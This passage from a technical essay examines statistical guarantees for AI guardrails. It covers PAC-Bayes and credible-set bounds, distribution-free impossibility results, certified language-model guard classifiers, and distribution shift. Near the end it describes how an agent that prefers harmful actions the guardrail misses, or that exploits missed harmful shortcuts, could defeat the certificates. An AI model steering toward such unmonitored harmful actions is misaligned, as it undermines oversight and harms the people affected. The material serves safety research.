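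This inequality could connect LawZero's safety case to the real world. In that 2026 paper, Bengio and colleagues say the posterior can be mistaken because of misspecification, insufficient data or a bad prior. In the inequality, misspecification corresponds to ε, insufficient data to a small n, and a bad prior to a small w(h).

Harm is only one of the things a theory predicts, and by the data-processing inequality, ignoring the others can't increase the divergence between the true and predicted distributions. So if p is the true probability of harm and q is the predicted one, kl(p, q) is at most the divergence for the whole observation.

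The usual next step is Pinsker's inequality, kl(p, q) ≥ 2(p − q)², which also gave the looser square-root form of the PAC-Bayes bound. If kl(p, q) is at most ε, it gives

p ≤ q + √(ε/2).

If the divergence is at most 0.0001 nats and the predicted probability of harm is one in a million, this allows a true probability of about 0.7%, or 7,000 times the prediction. That is far too pessimistic, because a true probability of 0.7% would give a divergence of about 0.056 nats, more than 500 times the limit.

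It is better to find the largest p that satisfies kl(p, q) ≤ ε. There is no formula for it, but *Machine Learning. The Science of Selection under Uncertainty* (2025) notes that a binary search finds such values easily, because kl is convex. Here the largest p is 0.0038%, or 38 in a million. The next table repeats the comparison for other divergences, still with a predicted harm of one in a million.

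| Divergence, in nats | Largest true harm by Pinsker | Largest true harm by inverting kl |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 7.1% | 0.16% |
| 0.001 | 2.2% | 0.023% |
| 0.0001 | 0.71% | 0.0038% |
| 0.00001 | 0.22% | 0.0008% |

Refined versions of Pinsker's inequality give bounds in between. One that *Fano's inequality for random variables* (2017) attributes to Ordentlich and Weinberger replaces the factor of 2 with a number that is at least ln(1/q), which is about 13.8 for a prediction of one in a million. This reduces the bound from 0.71% to 0.27%. Inverting kl is always at least as tight as any of these and takes almost no computation.

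A guardrail selects which actions to accept, and the mixture may predict less accurately on those than on the rest. If the guardrail accepts half of the actions, the divergence on that half can be twice the average. Doubling the divergence to 0.0002 nats raises the bound from 0.0038% to 0.0063%.

### Why log loss cannot verify the gap

The conversion needs a value for ε, and a developer might hope to read it off the log loss. But the expected log loss of a theory has two parts:

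expected log loss = entropy of the truth + divergence of the theory from the truth.

The entropy is the log loss that would remain even if the predicted probabilities were exactly right, because the outcome is partly random. We can estimate the total log loss from data, but not how much of it is entropy and how much comes from errors in the predicted probabilities.

Suppose a theory gives every action a 1% chance of harm, and 1% of actions do cause harm. The theory's log loss is 0.056 nats. In one world, every action causes harm at random with probability 1%, so all 0.056 nats are entropy and the theory is exactly right. In another world, one action in 100 has a hidden flaw that always causes harm, and the other 99 are safe. The entropy is then zero, and all 0.056 nats are divergence. If nothing in the recorded data distinguishes the flawed actions, both worlds produce the same data.

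Log loss can refute a claim that the gap between a theory and the truth is small. If a rival theory's log loss is 0.014 nats lower, the first theory's divergence from the truth is at least 0.014 nats. Log loss can confirm such a claim only when the loss itself is tiny. The loss is the divergence plus the entropy of the harm label, and entropy is never negative, so the divergence can be anything up to the full loss. Confirming a gap of 0.0001 nats this way would require a log loss of at most 0.0001 nats, which means predicting harm almost perfectly. In general, near-realizability is a weaker assumption than realizability but is no easier to test.

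### Averages and single actions

The average divergence can be small even when the divergence is large on the actions that matter. If one kind of action makes up one in 10,000 of the total, an average of 0.0001 nats allows a divergence of 1 nat on that kind. The true probability of harm from those actions could then be 9.5% when the mixture predicts one in a million.

A certificate from labelled data has the same weakness, because it bounds an average. A context here means the situation in which the agent proposes an action, together with the action itself. If the guardrail lets harm through with an average probability of 1.65%, then by Markov's inequality that probability is at least c in at most 1.65%/c of contexts. So it reaches 10% in at most 16.5% of contexts, and 50% in at most 3.3%. The guardrail might accept a harmful action every time in up to 1.65% of contexts.

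Colombo (2026), in *PAC-style Bounds on the Conditional Validity of Conformal Predictors*, proves the corresponding statement for conformal prediction without assuming anything about the distribution. He also uses Cantelli's inequality, which takes into account the variance of the error rate across inputs. In his experiments with a target error of 5%, the estimated variance was between about 0.007 and 0.015. With a variance of 0.01, Cantelli's inequality limits the error rate to 35% for at least nine inputs in ten, whereas Markov's inequality limits it to 50%. To use an estimated variance, though, the developer needs an estimate of the error rate at each input and a bound on that estimate's error.

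A guarantee for every context would be better than one that holds only on average. Barber, Candès and colleagues (2019), in *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference*, explain the difference with a doctor whose predictions are right for 95% of patients. The predictions could be wrong for every patient under 25 if they were right often enough for everyone else, so the average would not reassure a young patient. But no useful guarantee for every context is possible without assumptions about the distribution.

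Vovk proves this for classification using an argument from Lei and Wasserman's *Distribution Free Prediction Bands* (2012). Suppose a guardrail is allowed to accept a harmful action with probability at most 1%, in every context and under every distribution. Imagine a world in which every action is harmless, then change it so that every action in a tiny neighbourhood of one context is harmful. If one action in ten million falls in that neighbourhood, a sample of 10,000 actions has a 99.9% chance of containing none of them.

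The developer therefore almost always gets the same data in both worlds. In the altered world, the guardrail may accept the chosen action at most 1% of the time. In the original world, it behaves the same way except in the 0.1% of cases where the data differ, so it accepts the action, which is harmless there, at most 1.1% of the time. A smaller neighbourhood removes the extra 0.1%. The same argument applies in any context, so the guardrail has to reject about 99% of harmless actions.

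The argument requires that the exact context has no chance of recurring. If it recurs often, the developer can collect labels for that context alone. Lei and Wasserman show that when the prediction is a number instead of a label, the intervals have to be infinitely long.

A developer might settle for an estimate of each action's probability of harm, with an interval that contains the true probability 95% of the time, averaged over actions. *Is distribution-free inference possible for binary regression?* (Barber, 2020) shows that even this weaker requirement forces the intervals to be wide. If contexts never recur exactly, the intervals' average length has a lower bound that doesn't depend on the number of labels. When the true probability of harm is 1% for every action, the average length must be at least 10 percentage points for 95% intervals and 50 points for 99% intervals.

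This is again because the data can't exclude hidden differences between contexts. A constant 1% chance of harm looks the same as a case where 1% of contexts always lead to harm and the rest never do, so the intervals have to allow for both. Barber's result also means labels alone can't supply the error limit that Colombo's variance estimate needs. Similar limits apply to other quantities. *Distribution-Free Conditional Median Inference* (2021) concludes that inferring a conditional median is as hard as predicting the next outcome, and *Conditional predictive inference with Lᵏ-coverage control* (2025) lists further results for conditional means.

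### Guarantees for kinds of action

An average guarantee also implies a weaker guarantee for any group of actions, which Barber and colleagues derive by dividing the average by the group's share of all actions. The 1.65% average therefore allows at most 16.5% in any group that makes up a tenth of all actions, but it gives no useful bound for a group that makes up a hundredth. They also prove that if the guarantee has to cover every possible group above a given size, no conformal method can do meaningfully better than this division.

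Guarantees are much easier to give for groups chosen in advance. Suppose the developer divides actions into ten equally common kinds, such as running code, sending email and making payments, and has 1,000 labels for each. If the chosen rule errs on 1% of each kind, a separate PAC-Bayes certificate for each bounds its error rate at about 4.0%, with 95% confidence that all ten bounds hold. This is far better than 16.5%, and the only drawback is that the overall bound is looser than 1.65%. The method works because every kind recurs often enough to be sampled. Lei and Wasserman make the same point about their own version, which divides the inputs into small regions.

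The groups may also overlap, as long as the collection of possible groups isn't too rich, as measured by its VC dimension. Barber and colleagues' method gives nearly the best possible intervals of its type when this dimension is small compared with δn/ln²n, where δ is here the size of the smallest group as a fraction of the whole. For 10,000 labels and groups of at least a tenth, that ratio is about 12. If almost every set of 2n + 2 inputs can be shattered, meaning that the groups can pick out every subset of it, the simple division is again essentially the best method available. This would happen, for example, if each action were described by at least 20,001 numbers and any weighted sum of them could define a group.

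Lei and Wasserman's regions can shrink as data accumulate, and if the outcomes vary smoothly with the input, the guarantee approaches one that holds for every input. This replaces the assumption of realizability with one of smoothness, which is doubtful for a guardrail because changing one character in a command can make a harmless action destructive.

The Bayesian bound does hold for every context. The impossibility results don't apply to it because it isn't distribution-free. A world with harm hidden in a small set of contexts affects the bound only if some theory in the class describes that world. Vovk's altered world is constructed in the same way as the added clause about one untried action, which raised the Bayesian bound for that action to 100%. A Bayesian developer can exclude such a world by giving it too little prior weight to affect the bound, but the guarantee then depends on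 that choice being right.

Here too, a bound can do well on average and still fail for dangerous actions. In the bandit simulation by Bengio and colleagues, an agent chose among ten actions, and harm occurred if the reward exceeded a threshold. With a large α, the bound did well overall because of the less dangerous actions, but it was usually too low for actions whose true probability of harm was 50%.

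### What the confidence level adds

A false certificate places no limit on harm, so the 5% chance of one has to be added to the total risk. Suppose a developer deploys a guardrail only if its certificate is at most 1.65%. Then

probability that the developer deploys it and it lets the next action cause harm ≤ 1.65% + 5% = 6.65%.

Most of this total comes from the confidence level. Applying the 5% to the guardrails that reach deployment can also be misleading. If only one data set in ten produces a certificate that low, half of the deployed guardrails could have false certificates.

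The PAC-Bayes bound depends on δ only through its logarithm, so reducing δ from 5% to one in a million raises the certificate from 1.65% to just 1.90%. Adding δ to the certificate then still gives a total of about 1.90%. Colombo adds the failure probabilities in the same way when he extends his Markov bound to a predictor calibrated on one particular data set. With 10,000 calibration examples and a margin of two percentage points, the extra term is 0.03%.

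For the Bayesian bound, the same reduction in δ keeps theories in the credible set until they are about 20.7 nats behind the true one, instead of 9.9. In the running example, where the true harm rate is 1%, this raises the highest rate still in the set after 10,000 labels from about 1.5% to 1.8%. A failure would be more serious, though, because once the true theory drops out of the set, the bound is no longer guaranteed in any context. The near-realizability bound averages over the data, so it needs no δ but gives no assurance about any one data set.

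A smaller δ reduces only the risk of an unlucky sample. If there is a 2% chance that the labels are systematically wrong, or that the true theory is missing from the class, the bound on total risk can't be below 2%. The theorem doesn't provide that chance, so the developer has to judge it separately. The figures in the table below come from the running example unless a row is marked otherwise.

| Conversion | What the developer must assume | What it bounds | Example |
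|---|---|---|---|
| Error certificate | Correct labels, independent examples, unchanged distribution | Share of proposals that are harmful and accepted | 1.65% |
| Certificate divided by acceptance rate | The same, with a measured acceptance rate | Share of accepted actions that are harmful | 3.3% if half are accepted |
| Relative guarantee plus a limit on L* | The same, for old and new data | Risk of a rule not yet trained | About 6.3% |
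| Inverting the binary KL divergence | A theory close to the truth, and enough data | Average true harm, given the average prediction | 0.0038% at 0.0001 nats and a prediction of one in a million |
| Markov's inequality | A valid bound on the average | Share of contexts above a given level of harm | At most 16.5% of contexts reach 10% |
| Separate certificates | Kinds fixed in advance, with correct labels for each | Error rate for each kind of action | 4.0% for each of ten kinds |
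| Credible set | The true theory in the class, with prior weight above α/δ | Probability of harm in every context | Highest value under any theory in the set |

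## How small a probability of harm can be certified in practice?

A certificate computed from labelled actions depends on counting errors, and error counts provide little information about rare events. Suppose a developer tests a guardrail in n independent trials. In each trial, an agent proposes an action, the guardrail allows or blocks it, and a reviewer checks whether a harmful action got through. If this happens with probability p, the chance of n clean trials is (1 − p)ⁿ, which falls below 5% once p exceeds about 3/n, because ln 0.05 ≈ −3. After n clean trials, the 95% upper bound on p is therefore about 3/n, or 0.03% for 10,000 trials.

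This bound applies to a guardrail that the developer fixed before the trials. If the developer uses the same data to choose among rules, the cost of the choice comes on top. For a single rule with a clean record, the bound becomes

p ≤ ( 3 + KL(Q‖P) ) / n.

With 1,000 equally weighted rules, the divergence is 6.9 nats and the bound is about 9.9/n for n trials, or 0.1% for 10,000 trials. The Seeger–Maurer bound gave 0.15% here because it also covers rules that make errors.

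### A million actions

The chance that an agent causes harm at least once in N actions is at most N times the average probability of harm per action, whether or not the actions are independent. To certify that this chance is under 1% over a million actions, a developer needs a bound of 1 in 100 million per action, which takes 300 million clean trials. With 10,000 clean trials, the developer can certify a chance under 1% for only about 33 actions.

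| Actions to cover with a total risk of 1% | Limit per action | Clean trials, guardrail fixed in advance | Clean trials, guardrail chosen from 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | 99,000 |
| 10,000 | 1 in a million | 3 million | 9.9 million |
| 1,000,000 | 1 in 100 million | 300 million | 990 million |

If reviewers spend a minute on each trial, 300 million trials take about 2,500 working years. If one trial produces a harmful action, the 3 in the formula rises to 4.7 and the developer needs about 470 million trials. The table also leaves out the 5% chance (δ) that the certificate is false. To keep the sum of that chance and the risk of harm below 1%, the developer has to lower δ to about 0.13% and collect about 760 million trials with no harmful action.

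Bounding the rate of harmful proposals and the guardrail's miss rate separately doesn't reduce the work. Suppose 1 in 10,000 proposals is harmful and the guardrail misses at most 1 in 10,000 of those. Then at most 1 in 100 million proposals is harmful and gets through. Certifying the miss rate takes only 30,000 harmful proposals, if the guardrail catches them all, but finding that many means reviewing about 300 million proposals. Reviewers could write harmful examples themselves, but the certified miss rate would then apply only to the examples they wrote.

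A common target in civil aviation is at most one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours. By the same arithmetic, demonstrating this takes three billion hours without a failure, or about 340 years of testing on 1,000 machines. Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, concluded that no statistical method could establish such reliability for software. They also found that reliability growth models, which extrapolate from the falling failure rate as engineers find and fix faults, need excessive testing.

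Butler and Finelli extend the conclusion to fault-tolerant software, which runs several separately programmed versions on the assumption that they fail independently. A developer who puts two guardrails in series makes the same assumption. If each lets harm through in 1 of 10,000 trials and their failures are independent, both fail in 1 of 100 million. Confirming that joint rate from data takes about as many trials as testing the pair as a single guardrail. Littlewood, in *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability*, likewise finds that the levels of reliability one can scientifically justify are "relatively modest".

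### Certificates for language-model guardrails

In 2017, Gintare Karolina Dziugaite and Daniel Roy computed the first non-vacuous bounds for deep neural networks with many more parameters than training examples. Lamb, Torr and Rudner (2026) computed non-vacuous bounds for guardrails in *Tight PAC-Bayes Generalisation Guarantees for Large Language Model Judges*. Their guardrails are language models that read a prompt, usually with another model's response, and classify it as safe or unsafe.

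The study tested five existing guardrails: Llama Guard 3 with 1 and 8 billion parameters, and Qwen3Guard with 0.6, 4 and 8 billion. Developers who adopt one of these usually fine-tune it, training it further on examples labelled according to their own policy. The original parameters are fixed before anyone sees these examples, so they can be part of the prior, and only the change made by fine-tuning adds to the divergence.

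Lamb and colleagues measure that change by the number of bits needed to describe it. Their prior assigns a weight of at least about 2^−L to an update that can be described in L bits, so the divergence is at most about 0.69 nats per bit. The developer can count the bits in the file that stores the update.

LoRA, the most common method of fine-tuning with little compute, adds the product of two thin matrices to each of the model's large weight matrices. Even this update takes far too many bits to describe for the bound to be useful. One LoRA update to the smaller Llama Guard compressed to about two million bits, or 1.4 million nats. That is about 4.6 nats for each of the 300,567 examples, so the bound would be about 99% even if the guardrail had made no errors. Lamb and colleagues found that standard LoRA gave a vacuous bound in every case.

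They therefore trained much smaller updates. Their variant, LoRA-GT, trains only one, two or four numbers in each layer of the network. Fixed random matrices turn these numbers into changes to the layer's weights. After training, the developer rounds the numbers to a few bits each and stores one scale for all of them. With one two-bit number per layer, a 32-layer model needs 64 bits for the numbers and 16 for the scale, so the main part of the update fits in ten bytes and adds about 55 nats to the bound. The random seed, the choice of settings and the length of the description add a little more.

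The labelled data came from four public benchmarks. Egida pairs jailbreak attempts, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safety training, with responses from ten models. Five people labelled each response, and the majority label was used. OpenAI Moderation contains user prompts without responses. The responses in Aegis 2.0 came from Mistral-7B, and those in BeaverTails came from Alpaca-7B. The table gives the range over the five guardrails, and each certificate holds with 95% confidence.

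| Benchmark | Examples used for training and certificate | LoRA-GT certificate | LoRA-GT error on test data | Standard LoRA error on test data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Egida | 792 | 36.0–39.5% | 14.3–20.4% | 8.7–11.2% |
| OpenAI Moderation | 1,344 | 25.8–30.5% | 13.4–20.2% | 8.0–11.6% |
| Aegis 2.0 | 28,984 | 17.8–32.2% | 13.9–28.2% | 10.6–11.8% |
| BeaverTails | 300,567 | 16.9–22.6% | 16.2–21.3% | 14.0–14.6% |

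On Egida, the certificates are about 20 points above the test error, mostly because 55 nats is a lot for 792 examples. On BeaverTails, the best certificate is only 0.7 points above the same guardrail's test error. More data could hardly improve that certificate, because nearly all of the 16.9% is actual disagreement with the labels. To lower it, a developer would need a better guardrail or more consistent labels.

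The last two columns show how much accuracy the small updates lost. On Egida, the guardrails with useful certificates made roughly one and a half to two times as many errors as those with vacuous bounds. A guardrail's certificate depended less on the size of the guardrail than on the size of the update. When Lamb and colleagues ranked five kinds of update by description length, the ranking matched the order of the certificates in 39 of 40 combinations of guardrail, benchmark and loss.

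Rounding the numbers more coarsely shortens the description but also changes what the guardrail does. Going from four bits per number to two saves 64 bits, or 44 nats, on the 32-layer model, which is 0.056 nats per example on Egida but only 0.00015 on BeaverTails. Across all the LoRA-GT updates, two-bit rounding raised the risk on the certification data by 0.065 on average, compared with 0.004 for four-bit rounding. On average, two-bit rounding therefore gave better certificates on the two small benchmarks, and four-bit rounding gave better ones on the two large benchmarks.

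Lamb and colleagues also certify the Brier risk, which is the average squared difference between the guardrail's predicted probability and the 0-or-1 label. The certificates lie between 0.129 and 0.160 on BeaverTails and between 0.307 and 0.337 on Egida. The Egida certificates are non-vacuous, but they do not show that the guardrail's probabilities are better than always predicting one half, which has a Brier risk of 0.25.

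All of these bounds require the original guardrail to be independent of the certification data. The benchmarks are public, and Lamb and colleagues say only that they are not aware of the guardrails having originally been trained on them. If any of the guardrails were, the prior would depend on the certification data and the theorem would not apply.

### Holding out data instead

A simpler method is to set aside some labelled examples, train on the rest, and count the guardrail's errors on the examples set aside. For those examples, the guardrail is fixed in advance. The divergence disappears from the bound, which becomes

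kl( held-out error, true risk ) ≤ ln(1/δ) / number of held-out examples.

With no errors, this is the 3/n rule again. The drawback is that the guardrail has fewer examples to learn from.

Lamb and colleagues compared the PAC-Bayes certificate with the held-out bound while holding out between 0.1% and 50% of the training data. When they held out very little, the PAC-Bayes certificate was lower by up to 27 points on Egida and 24 on OpenAI Moderation. The held-out bound became the lower of the two when they held out about 10% on these two benchmarks and about 1% on Aegis. On BeaverTails, the two stayed within three points of each other.

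PAC-Bayes compares less well if the developer can also use a standard LoRA update, because the held-out bound does not depend on the size of the update. The best LoRA guardrail erred on 8.7% of the 196 examples in the Egida test set. Even after correcting for the choice among 30 combinations of guardrail and settings, this gives a certificate of about 17.6%, less than half the best PAC-Bayes figure of 36.0%. On the 33,396 test examples of BeaverTails, the same calculation gives about 14.7%, compared with 16.9% for PAC-Bayes. A developer who can spare 200 examples will therefore usually get both a better guardrail and a better certificate by holding them out.

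PAC-Bayes is more useful when labels are so scarce that training needs them all. Its certificate can also guide the choice of settings. For the smaller Llama Guard, Lamb and colleagues chose the LoRA-GT settings once by the lowest certificate and once by the lowest error on a held-out tenth of the data. The average test error was similar, at 21.7% when selecting by certificate and 20.9% when selecting by held-out error. On Egida, selecting by held-out error gave a longer update with a certificate of 56.8%, compared with 39.4% when selecting by certificate.

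### What a certificate of 16.9% means for harm

The best BeaverTails certificate means the guardrail disagrees with the labels on at most 16.9% of prompts and responses like those in the benchmark. If the labels are right, it lets through at most 169,000 harmful responses per million it checks. If it accepts half of the responses, up to about a third of those it accepts could be harmful.

The true figures are probably lower, because the certificate also counts harmless responses that the guardrail rejects. But 16.9% is about 17 million times the limit of 1 in 100 million, so a bound on accepted harmful responses alone would still be far too high.

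Even if a ten-byte update makes no errors on n labelled examples, the bound is at least 58/n, so certifying a probability of 1 in 100 million takes about 5.8 billion examples. With the 300,567 examples in BeaverTails, the bound could not fall below about 0.02%. A certificate also covers only the generator and prompts that produced the examples, and an agent's own actions may change both.

### Upper and lower bounds for a single prompt

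*Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues, 2026) bounds the probability that a language model gives a harmful response to one fixed prompt. The only randomness is in how the model generates its response. It produces one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, drawing each from a probability distribution. A setting called temperature controls how often the model picks less likely tokens.

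A developer needs an upper bound on this probability for approval, because it limits how likely harm can be. A lower bound shows that harm has at least a certain probability, so it can only count against the model. Nazeri and colleagues compute both bounds, using different methods.

The upper bound comes from sampling responses and computing a Clopper–Pearson interval, which is derived directly from the binomial distribution. Because the interval is two-sided, n responses with none harmful give an upper bound of about 3.7/n at 95% confidence, instead of the one-sided 3/n. Each experiment had a budget of 1,000 tokens, which allowed 11 to 95 responses in the runs where none was harmful. The upper bounds in those runs ranged from 3.8% to 28.4%. Sampling gave a lower bound of zero, as it always does when no sampled response is harmful.

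Their new method finds better lower bounds by searching for harmful responses. The model gives every token a probability, so the exact probability of a complete response is the product of its tokens' probabilities. If the search finds different harmful responses, the total probability of harm is at least the sum of their probabilities. This bound holds with certainty even if the search is poor, though a poor search makes it smaller.

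The possible responses form a tree that branches at every token and is too large to search in full. To guide the search, Nazeri and colleagues compare the model's internal activations on 64 harmful and 64 harmless responses. The average difference gives a direction associated with harm, and the search extends partial responses that are probable and whose activations are close to that direction. Once a partial response is harmful, the search adds its probability to the total and stops extending it, because nothing that follows can make it harmless.

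For a 3-billion-parameter Llama model and a prompt about robbing a bank, the best lower bound was 1.3 in a million. Sampling at the same settings gave an upper bound of 10%, about 75,000 times higher, and the true probability could be anywhere between the two. For other prompts and models, the lower bounds were much smaller, some below 10⁻³⁰.

Even a tiny lower bound on the probability of harm can refute a safety claim. If a developer claimed that the model answers this prompt harmfully at most once in 100 million tries, the lower bound of 1.3 in a million would disprove it. Someone who sent the prompt a million times would have at least about a 74% chance of getting one or more harmful responses. The overall rate of harm would also depend on how often people send such prompts.

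When harm is common, sampling gives the better lower bound. In one experiment with an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, 8.6% of the sampled responses were harmful. Sampling put the true probability between 2.4% and 20.7%, while the search found a lower bound of only 4 in a billion.

The search could in principle also give an upper bound, by adding up the probabilities of harmless responses and subtracting the total from 1. But to certify a probability of harm of at most 1 in 100 million, it would have to find nearly all the responses the model could give. Sampling 300 million responses to a single prompt is more realistic, since a computer can generate and check them, but it is not realistic for every prompt that users might send.

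An automatic check brings back the problem of wrong labels. In most of these experiments, a response counted as harmful if it contained a word from a short list. For a prompt about hacking a neighbour's Wi-Fi, one listed word was the name of a programming package also used for legitimate network analysis. The bounds are exact for the chosen definition of harm, but that definition may count harmless responses as harmful and miss harmful ones that use other words.

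### Bounding a guardrail's own score

*C-SafeGen* (Kang, Chen and Li, 2026) bounds risk over a distribution of prompts instead of for one prompt. Whenever the language model completes a claim, a guardrail model scores the text so far. If the score is too bad, the system deletes the claim and generates another. If it gets stuck, it adds random changes to the language model's stored internal state to get more varied text.

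Kang and colleagues compute the certificate from a set of calibration prompts. They define the risk of each response as 1 minus the probability that the guardrail assigns to "safe". They average these risks, compute two upper bounds, one by inverting kl and one from the binomial distribution, and use the smaller. The method requires no assumption about a true hypothesis and no access to the guardrail's training data.

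The proof bounds only the average risk over responses, although the theorem is worded as if it bounded the risk of each one. A single response can therefore have a much higher risk.

A second theorem lets the developer choose among several configurations of the system by dividing the permitted failure probability among them, as the union bound does for rules. Kang and colleagues set a target risk of 10% and tested two Llama 3.1 models on two sets of harmful requests, with added text optimised to defeat the models' safety training. The measured risk stayed below 10% for every certified configuration they tested.

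If the average risk on the calibration prompts is 5%, only about 180 prompts are enough to certify a risk of at most 10% with 95% confidence. With 500 prompts and no measured risk, the bound could not fall below about 0.6%.

The claim-by-claim method was also faster than generating ten responses and keeping the safest. It took about seven seconds per request, or less than five when the guardrail reused its earlier computations, while generating ten responses and choosing among them took more than 40.

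The main weakness is that the guardrail that filters the text also measures its risk. If it fails to recognise some kind of harmful response, those responses pass the filter and count as safe in the certificate. Kang and colleagues acknowledge that the certification depends heavily on the guardrail's quality. To bound actual harm, a developer has to add the guardrail's error rate on the responses that the system produces. Suppose the guardrail labels each response safe or unsafe, and labels at most 10% unsafe. If it disagreed with correct labels on up to 16.9% of responses, as in the best BeaverTails certificate, as many as 26.9% could be harmful. The developer would also need a new certificate for the error rate, because responses that have passed a filter differ from those in BeaverTails.

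| Work | Kind of bound | What it bounds | Figures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lamb and colleagues | Upper, 95% confidence | Average disagreement with benchmark labels | 16.9–39.5% |
| Nazeri and colleagues, sampling | Upper, 95% confidence | Harmful responses to one prompt | 3.8–28.4% with no harmful sample |
| Nazeri and colleagues, search | Lower, certain | Harmful responses to one prompt | At most 1.3 in a million |
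| Kang and colleagues | Upper, high confidence | Average risk as scored by a guardrail | Target of 10% |

### The price of caution when a theory is true

The Bayesian bound can be small without hundreds of millions of trials, because a theory can predict that an action is safe before anybody has tried it. The drawback is caution, which Bengio and colleagues measured in a simulation built to satisfy realizability.

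An agent operates a device by repeatedly choosing among ten actions. Each action is described by ten features, each present or absent at random. A hidden list marks which features are valuable, and an action's average reward is the number of valuable features it has. The actual reward is this average plus random noise with a standard deviation of 1. If a reward exceeds a threshold, the device explodes and the episode ends. Otherwise the episode lasts up to 25 steps. The agent seeks high rewards, but rewards that are too high cause harm, as when a company's profits conflict with safety.

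Each of the 1,024 possible hidden lists is a theory. The agent starts with equal weights on all of them, so the true theory has a prior weight of 1 in 1,024. It updates these weights after every reward and favours actions with a high expected reward.

Bengio and colleagues compared four kinds of guardrail over 10,000 episodes. Each rejects an action when its estimate of the probability of harm exceeds a limit C, and the episode ends if it rejects all ten actions. The first guardrail uses the highest estimate in the credible set, the second uses the simpler rule for i.i.d. data, the third averages over the posterior, and the fourth uses the true theory, which would not be available in practice.

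Even the cheating guardrail allowed many explosions when C was 10%, because the risk accumulates. If every action had a 10% chance of causing an explosion, the chance of at least one within 25 steps would be about 93%. With a small enough C, the cheating guardrail allowed almost no explosions. The averaging guardrail allowed none when C was small and many when C was large. It generally earned less than the cheating guardrail.

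The results for the credible set depended strongly on α. With α close to 1, the set contained few theories, and the guardrail rarely rejected an action, so explosions were frequent. With α close to 0, the guardrail rejected almost every action, so there were few explosions and little reward, even at large C. At intermediate values of α, it performed much like simple averaging, sometimes with less reward and more explosions. The guardrail based on the i.i.d. rule was about as cautious as the credible set with a small α, although its assumption of i.i.d. data was false.

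A calculation for the first step shows why the credible-set guardrail is more cautious than the averaging one. The explosion threshold is the expected average reward of the best of the ten actions, about 4.1. For an action with four features, the most alarming theory is that all four are valuable, which makes the average reward 4 and the chance of an explosion about 45%. Averaged over all 1,024 theories, the chance is only about 7%. With C at 10%, the averaging guardrail therefore accepts this action and the credible-set guardrail rejects it.

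When α is small enough for the theorem, all 1,024 theories are in the credible set at the start, and the guardrail accepts only actions with two features or fewer. In about 57% of episodes, none of the ten actions qualifies and the episode ends before the agent acts, so it never observes the rewards that would have removed the alarming theories from the set.

Raising α avoids this but weakens the guarantee. For 95% confidence, α has to be below 0.05/1,024, or about 0.00005. Once α reaches 1/1,024, the theorem guarantees nothing. The settings that give a strong guarantee allow the agent to do very little, even though the class is tiny and contains the true theory, whose exact prior weight the designers know.

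## What remains of the bound when the system's actions change the data?

In the bandit simulation, each action affected what the agent learned and therefore what it tried next. The Bayesian bound allows this, but a certificate computed from labelled actions requires independent examples from the same distribution as the actions in deployment. This condition can fail if the developer connects the guardrail to a newer agent, if the agent meets situations missing from the labelled data, or if the agent tries many actions until the guardrail accepts one.

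Lamb and colleagues note that a developer has to recompute their guardrail certificates if a change to the language model being checked, its system prompt or its users' prompts alters the distribution. The labelled data may include attacks, but the certificates then hold only if future attacks come from the same distribution as the recorded ones.

### Multiplying by the density ratio

Let S(a) be the probability of an action a, together with its context, in the labelled data, and let T(a) be its probability in deployment. The density ratio T(a)/S(a) is how many times likelier the action has become. Suppose it is at most C for every action, and that the same actions are harmful as before. If ℓ(a) is the guardrail's loss on action a, then

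risk in deployment = Σ T(a)ℓ(a) ≤ Σ C·S(a)ℓ(a) = C × risk on the labelled distribution.

In the running example, at most 0.56% of proposals are harmful actions that the guardrail accepts. If a new agent proposes each action at most five times as often as the old one did, the limit becomes 2.8%. Dividing a certificate by the acceptance rate is a special case of the same calculation. Here C is 2, because discarding the rejected half of all proposals makes each remaining action twice as likely.

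Suppose the agent samples k actions and proposes the one it scores highest. It can propose an action a only if a is among the k samples, which has probability at most k × S(a), so C is at most k. *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* (2024) gives bounds for a family of divergences, and the bound for the divergence that corresponds to the largest density ratio also limits that ratio to k. *Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy* (2024) proves that the KL divergence is smaller, at most ln k − (k − 1)/k, or about 3.6 nats for 100 samples.

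A small KL divergence is less reassuring than it looks. The next table starts from the 0.56% certificate. Its third column gives the chance that at least one of the k samples is a harmful action the guardrail would accept. The last column uses only the limit on the KL divergence.

| Samples k | Bound from C = k | Chance that a sample is harmful and passes | Bound from KL alone |
|---|---|---|---|
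| 10 | 5.6% | 5.5% | 40% |
| 100 | 56% | 43% | 80% |
| 1,000 | Vacuous | 99.6% | Vacuous |

An agent reaches the third column if it always prefers harmful actions that pass the guardrail. An agent trained only to complete tasks could come close if the harmful shortcuts that the guardrail misses are also the quickest way to finish.

Training can change the probabilities far more than sampling does. Developers often train a model to earn high rewards while penalising its KL divergence from the original model. With a penalty of strength β, the ideal result gives each action its original probability times exp(reward/β), rescaled so that the probabilities sum to 1. If rewards lie between 0 and 1 and β is 0.1, an action can become up to about 22,000 times more likely. As β approaches zero, the model puts all its probability on the action with the highest reward. If the original model proposed that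 action once in a billion times, C approaches a billion, and multiplying by it would make any certificate computed from a realistic number of labels useless.

### Actions that the labelled data could not contain

The ratio is infinite for an action that had no chance of appearing in the labelled data. Germain, Habrard and colleagues (2015), in *A New PAC-Bayesian Perspective on Domain Adaptation*, handle such actions separately. The risk of a randomised guardrail is half the rate at which two rules drawn from the posterior disagree, plus the rate at which both are wrong. Measuring disagreement requires no labels, so a developer can measure it on deployment actions and correct only the other part:

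risk in deployment ≤ ½ × disagreement in deployment + C × rate at which both rules are wrong on labelled data + η.

Here η is at most the share of deployment actions that lie outside the range of the labelled data. Suppose two rules disagree on 3% of deployment actions and are both wrong on 0.5% of labelled actions, C is 4, and 1% of deployment actions lie outside that range. The bound is then 1.5% + 2% + 1% = 4.5%, before adding any margin for estimating these rates from samples.

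Germain and colleagues also give versions that use an average of the ratio instead of its maximum, so a few extreme actions no longer make the bound infinite. If the root-mean-square ratio is 2, the middle term becomes 2 × √0.005, or 14%. The square root makes this version loose for guardrails with low error rates.

### The error of the best joint rule

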